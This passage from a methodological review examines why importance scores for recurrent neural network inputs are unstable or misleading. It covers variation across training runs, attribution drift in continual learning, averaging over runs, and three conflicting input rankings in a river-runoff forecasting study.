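Neuroscientists who train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits have found the same variety inside the networks. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) trained networks with two inputs to give a high output only when both were active. The networks learned the rule, but their hidden units settled into different states, even in networks of 500 units. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions to each of its tasks, although a handful of mechanisms accounted for all of them. It distinguished the solutions partly by testing the networks on inputs beyond those used in training.

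*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms and found that the structures producing the rhythms depended on the starting weights. Some features recurred across runs, such as the relative independence of the units that generate the slowest rhythm, and the paper recommends repeated runs to distinguish such features from those that arise by chance. Repeated runs still sample only some of the possible solutions, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for ones that standard training tends to miss.

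Whether this variety is a problem for an importance score depends on how the networks differ. Renumbering the hidden units is harmless, because it changes most of the weight matrices but leaves every column norm the same. Other changes alter the column norms without changing any prediction. Any resulting change in ranking is then an error, because the networks rely on each input to the same extent. Networks can also agree on the training data but diverge elsewhere. They may then rely on different inputs, in which case a correct score should differ between them. An analyst therefore cannot tell from an unstable ranking alone whether the score is at fault, and would also need to compare the networks' predictions on inputs where only one variable changes.

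### Explanations that drift

If a network keeps learning after deployment, an earlier explanation may also no longer describe it. In *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise ten spoken words, two at a time. Each recording had 101 time steps and 40 sound-frequency features. After the last pair, they compared the attributions for the first two words with those of a network of the same type that had learned all ten words together.

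One of the three recurrent networks was an LSTM. The other two, an echo state network and a network of random oscillators, kept their random input and recurrent weights fixed and trained only the output weights. The table shows results for training with replay, which mixes stored examples of old words into training on new ones. The attributions are Shapley-based, and lower drift means closer agreement with the network trained on all the words at once.

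| Network | Accuracy, all words together (%) | Accuracy, in stages with replay (%) | Drift, first word | Drift, second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Echo state network | 97 | 94 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Random oscillators | 99 | 93 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

The networks had similar accuracy, but the LSTM's attributions drifted much further. However, the measure of drift is crude:

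$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac1K\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K \max(0,S_k) - \sum_{k=1}^K\max(0,J_k)\Big)^2 ,$$

where $S_k$ and $J_k$ are the attributions to input value $k$ in the two networks. It compares only the totals. If one network gives all the credit to the first time step and the other gives the same amount to the last, the drift is zero. The LSTM trained without replay even had lower drift, 0.38 and 0.67, although it had forgotten most of the words and was only 18% accurate.

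Cossu and colleagues therefore also used a measure that standardises the attributions and compares them in blocks of four time steps, with lower scores meaning closer to the reference. With replay, the LSTM scored 0.52 and 0.47 for the two words, the echo state network 0.08 and 0.15, and the oscillators 0.24 on both. The LSTM was thus the furthest from the reference, which supports the main finding. Without replay, the LSTM scored 0.52 for both words, so replay raised its accuracy from 18% to 90% but barely brought its attributions closer to the reference. Part of the LSTM's distance may be ordinary variation between runs, because two LSTMs trained on all the words from different starting weights would not give identical attributions.

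A model's accuracy does not show whether the explanation still holds, so anyone who updates a model needs to compute new importance scores each time.

### What an average over runs describes

Averaging scores over many networks reduces the effect of chance, but it also changes what the scores describe. Suppose two rain gauges always give the same reading, and that out of ten networks, seven use only gauge A and three use only gauge B. If a used gauge scores 1 and an unused one 0, the average scores are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. These averages correctly describe what training tends to produce, but no single network has those scores. If the forecaster's own network is one of the three that use gauge B, the averages rank its gauges in the wrong order. A vote across the networks would also wrongly put gauge A first.

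Averaging the importance scores of several networks would not give the scores of an ensemble, which averages the networks' predictions. If gauges A and B have identical readings with variance 1, shuffling A raises the squared error by 2 for a network that uses only A and by 0 for one that uses only B. The average increase is 1, but the increase for an ensemble of the two is only 0.5. To explain an ensemble, an analyst has to shuffle the input for the whole ensemble at once.

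A ranking can be stable across training runs and still be wrong. Averaging over runs reduces random errors, but an error built into the method recurs in every run. Column norms, for instance, leave out memory, so they can favour the same wrong input each time. The learned gates in the EEG study disagreed with retraining for all nine seeds. In echo state networks, an extreme case, the column norms stay constant through any amount of further training, but the ranking reflects only the random starting weights.

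### Three rankings of the Ajichay inputs

In the runoff study by Saadatfar and colleagues, three methods ranked the same model's inputs very differently. The model combines five LSTMs that use data from the last two to six days. Its training data came from January to June of each year from 2010 to 2016. The model explained 81% of the variance in runoff in 2017 and 91% in 2018, so poor predictions probably don't explain the disagreement. The table shows each input's rank by the three methods, with 1 the most important. Rows that cover four zones list the ranks in order from zone 1 to zone 4.

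| Input | Permutation | Gradient | LSTM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day mean of runoff | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Three-day standard deviation of runoff | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Previous day's runoff | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Month (cosine) | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Month (sine) | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Snow cover | 5, 6, 10, 7 | 8, 4, 12, 17 | 12, 9, 16, 7 |
| Precipitation | 8, 9, 12, 13 | 15, 14, 16, 13 | 1, 13, 6, 8 |
| Temperature | 16, 17, 14, 15 | 9, 7, 5, 10 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |

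The following rank correlations are arithmetic from these ranks, with the two inputs tied for seventh place by weights sharing an average position:

- permutation and gradient: 0.43
- gradient and weights: −0.20
- permutation and weights: −0.54

The last figure is more than twice 0.25, the standard deviation expected by chance for 17 unrelated inputs. But these inputs come in related groups, so chance could more easily produce a figure this large.

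The runoff and temperature inputs produce most of the pattern. Permutation ranks the three runoff inputs first and the four temperatures last, while the weights rank the temperatures second to fifth and runoff no higher than tenth. Among the other ten inputs, the correlation between permutation and weights is only 0.12. Permutation and gradient agree mainly because both rank the three runoff inputs highest. Their correlation across the remaining 14 inputs is −0.02.

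#### Possible causes

The summary statistics in the study suggest that the inputs were duplicated. The minimum, average and maximum temperature all fall by 1.95 °C from zone 1 to zone 2, by 3.25 °C from zone 2 to zone 3, and by 3.74 or 3.75 °C from zone 3 to zone 4. Subtracting a constant for altitude from a single temperature series would produce this pattern, although Saadatfar and colleagues describe data from four stations. Compared with zone 1, average and maximum precipitation are both about 14% higher in zone 2 and 29% higher in zone 3, which fits a single series multiplied by constants. Scaling every input to the range from 0 to 1 removes both added constants and multipliers, so if this reading is right, the model received four identical temperature inputs and four identical precipitation inputs.

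Chance would then explain why precipitation in zone 1 ranks first by weights. The other three copies ranked 6th, 8th and 13th, and only the random starting weights could make identical inputs rank differently. Duplication could also explain why temperature ranks low by permutation. If four identical inputs contribute equally to the prediction, shuffling one changes their combined contribution by a quarter as much as shuffling all four together, so the squared error rises by only a sixteenth as much. The model might rely heavily on temperature even though each copy scores low.

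Leftover starting weights might explain why temperature ranks so high by weights. Equal sharing does not, because it would lower the weights of each copy too. Suppose the combined effect of four identical inputs shrinks to zero during training. Without weight decay, gradient descent moves all four columns by the same amount, and each column keeps on average about 87% of its starting length ($\sqrt{3/4}$). The columns can therefore stay long even if the network does not use temperature.

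Scaling inputs to the range from 0 to 1 favours those with rare peaks in a ranking by weights. This could raise precipitation, whose average in zone 1 is 3% of its maximum, but it does not explain why temperature ranked above runoff. Runoff also has rare peaks, and its standard deviation, estimated from the reported errors, was about 7% of the recorded range in 2017 and 14% in 2018. Temperature has its average near the middle of its range, so scaling should have favoured runoff over temperature.

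The input weights also don't account for later computation in the network. Fusion layers combine the outputs of the five LSTMs, and if those layers give almost no weight to one LSTM's output, that LSTM's input weights have little effect on the forecast, however large they are. The input weights also don't show how long an input's effect lasts within each LSTM.

Permutation has its own weaknesses on these data. The three runoff inputs describe overlapping days, so shuffling one can pair a high three-day mean with three dry days. The model's errors on such impossible combinations could inflate the scores of all three inputs. Some of the permutation tests also used single months, in which temperature varies less than from January to June, and this would lower its score. This cannot be the full explanation, because the cosine of the month ranked fourth even though the month is constant within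 a single month's data.

The results don't distinguish between these causes, because the study gives one ranking per method for one trained model and does not shuffle related inputs together. Two further tests could use the existing data. Shuffling all four temperatures at once, and then all three runoff inputs, would show how much the model relies on each group. Training the same model several times would show whether precipitation in zone 1 still ranks first.

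#### What the overall ranking hides

Saadatfar and colleagues also give an overall ranking without explaining how they computed it. The ranking follows the sum of each input's three ranks, except that temperature in zone 3 (22) comes fourth, ahead of the three-day mean of runoff (18) and snow cover in zone 2 (19).

Adding the ranks makes an input look moderately important when the methods strongly disagree about it. Precipitation in zone 1 (ranks 8, 15 and 1) comes seventh overall, and snow cover in zone 1 (5, 8 and 12) comes eighth. Their overall ranks make the two inputs look similar and hide the fact that the methods placed precipitation anywhere from 1st to 15th. The cosine of the month comes third overall, ahead of the three-day mean of runoff, although permutation and gradient both rank the runoff mean higher.

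The three methods do not have equal influence on the total either. The correlation of the summed ranks works out to 0.79 with the gradient ranking, 0.58 with the permutation ranking and 0.17 with the weight ranking. The gradient method has the most influence because its ranking differs least from the other two, which is not evidence that it is the most accurate. If the manager wants to know which inputs the network relies on, adding a poor measure of reliance to a better one makes the answer less accurate.

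According to the paper's conclusion, all three methods show that recent runoff and the season matter most, but only two of them support this for recent runoff.

### Practice in other fields

Most users of weight-based scores don't see such disagreements, because they train one network and apply one method. For a thesis, Luíza da Costa reviewed 311 papers from 2015 to October 2020 that used these scores, many of them in engineering. Of these, 252 scored a single network, 38 trained several networks and scored the most accurate, and 21 averaged scores across 4 to 10,000 networks. Garson's method appeared in 77.5% of the papers, even though it had done worst in the 2004 simulations.

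Scoring one network is reasonable if the score is valid and the aim is to explain that network. It becomes a problem when the paper draws conclusions about the river, material or disease being modelled. One group in the review, predicting membrane clogging in wastewater treatment, trained ten networks of the same design and found that Garson's method never ranked the inputs in the same order twice. The group left the method's results out of the rest of its study.

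In a classifier with three classes, each input has a separate weight-based score for each of the three outputs, so the user also has to choose which scores to report. When da Costa tried the R package NeuralNetTools on such a network, it returned the scores for the first output without a warning.

Medical researchers have sometimes used a different method to score input importance for each model. Mohammadi, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Identify Patients at Risk of Uncontrolled Hypertension*, trained a logistic regression and an LSTM on the records of 14,407 patients. They ranked the regression's inputs by the absolute size of their weights, but used integrated gradients for the LSTM because its weights are harder to interpret. The two models had similar AUROCs, 0.719 and 0.714. The regression's largest weight was on the last systolic blood pressure, but the LSTM's highest score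 was for the time between visits, nearly three times the score for the last systolic reading.

This difference could come from the models or from the methods. Integrated gradients also work on a logistic regression, so applying them to both models would have ruled out one explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues judged the rankings mainly by whether they matched intuition. This is a weak test because recent runoff, rain and temperature are all plausible drivers of a river fed partly by snow, so any of the three Ajichay rankings would have matched intuition.

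In molecular biology, *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) compares Shapley-based rankings between training runs before relying on them. It also trains separate random forests on the top 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the molecules. Like retraining on the top-ranked inputs, this tests whether the selected molecules are useful for prediction, which a biologist needs to know when choosing what to measure in the next experiment. It does not test which of them the original network relied on.
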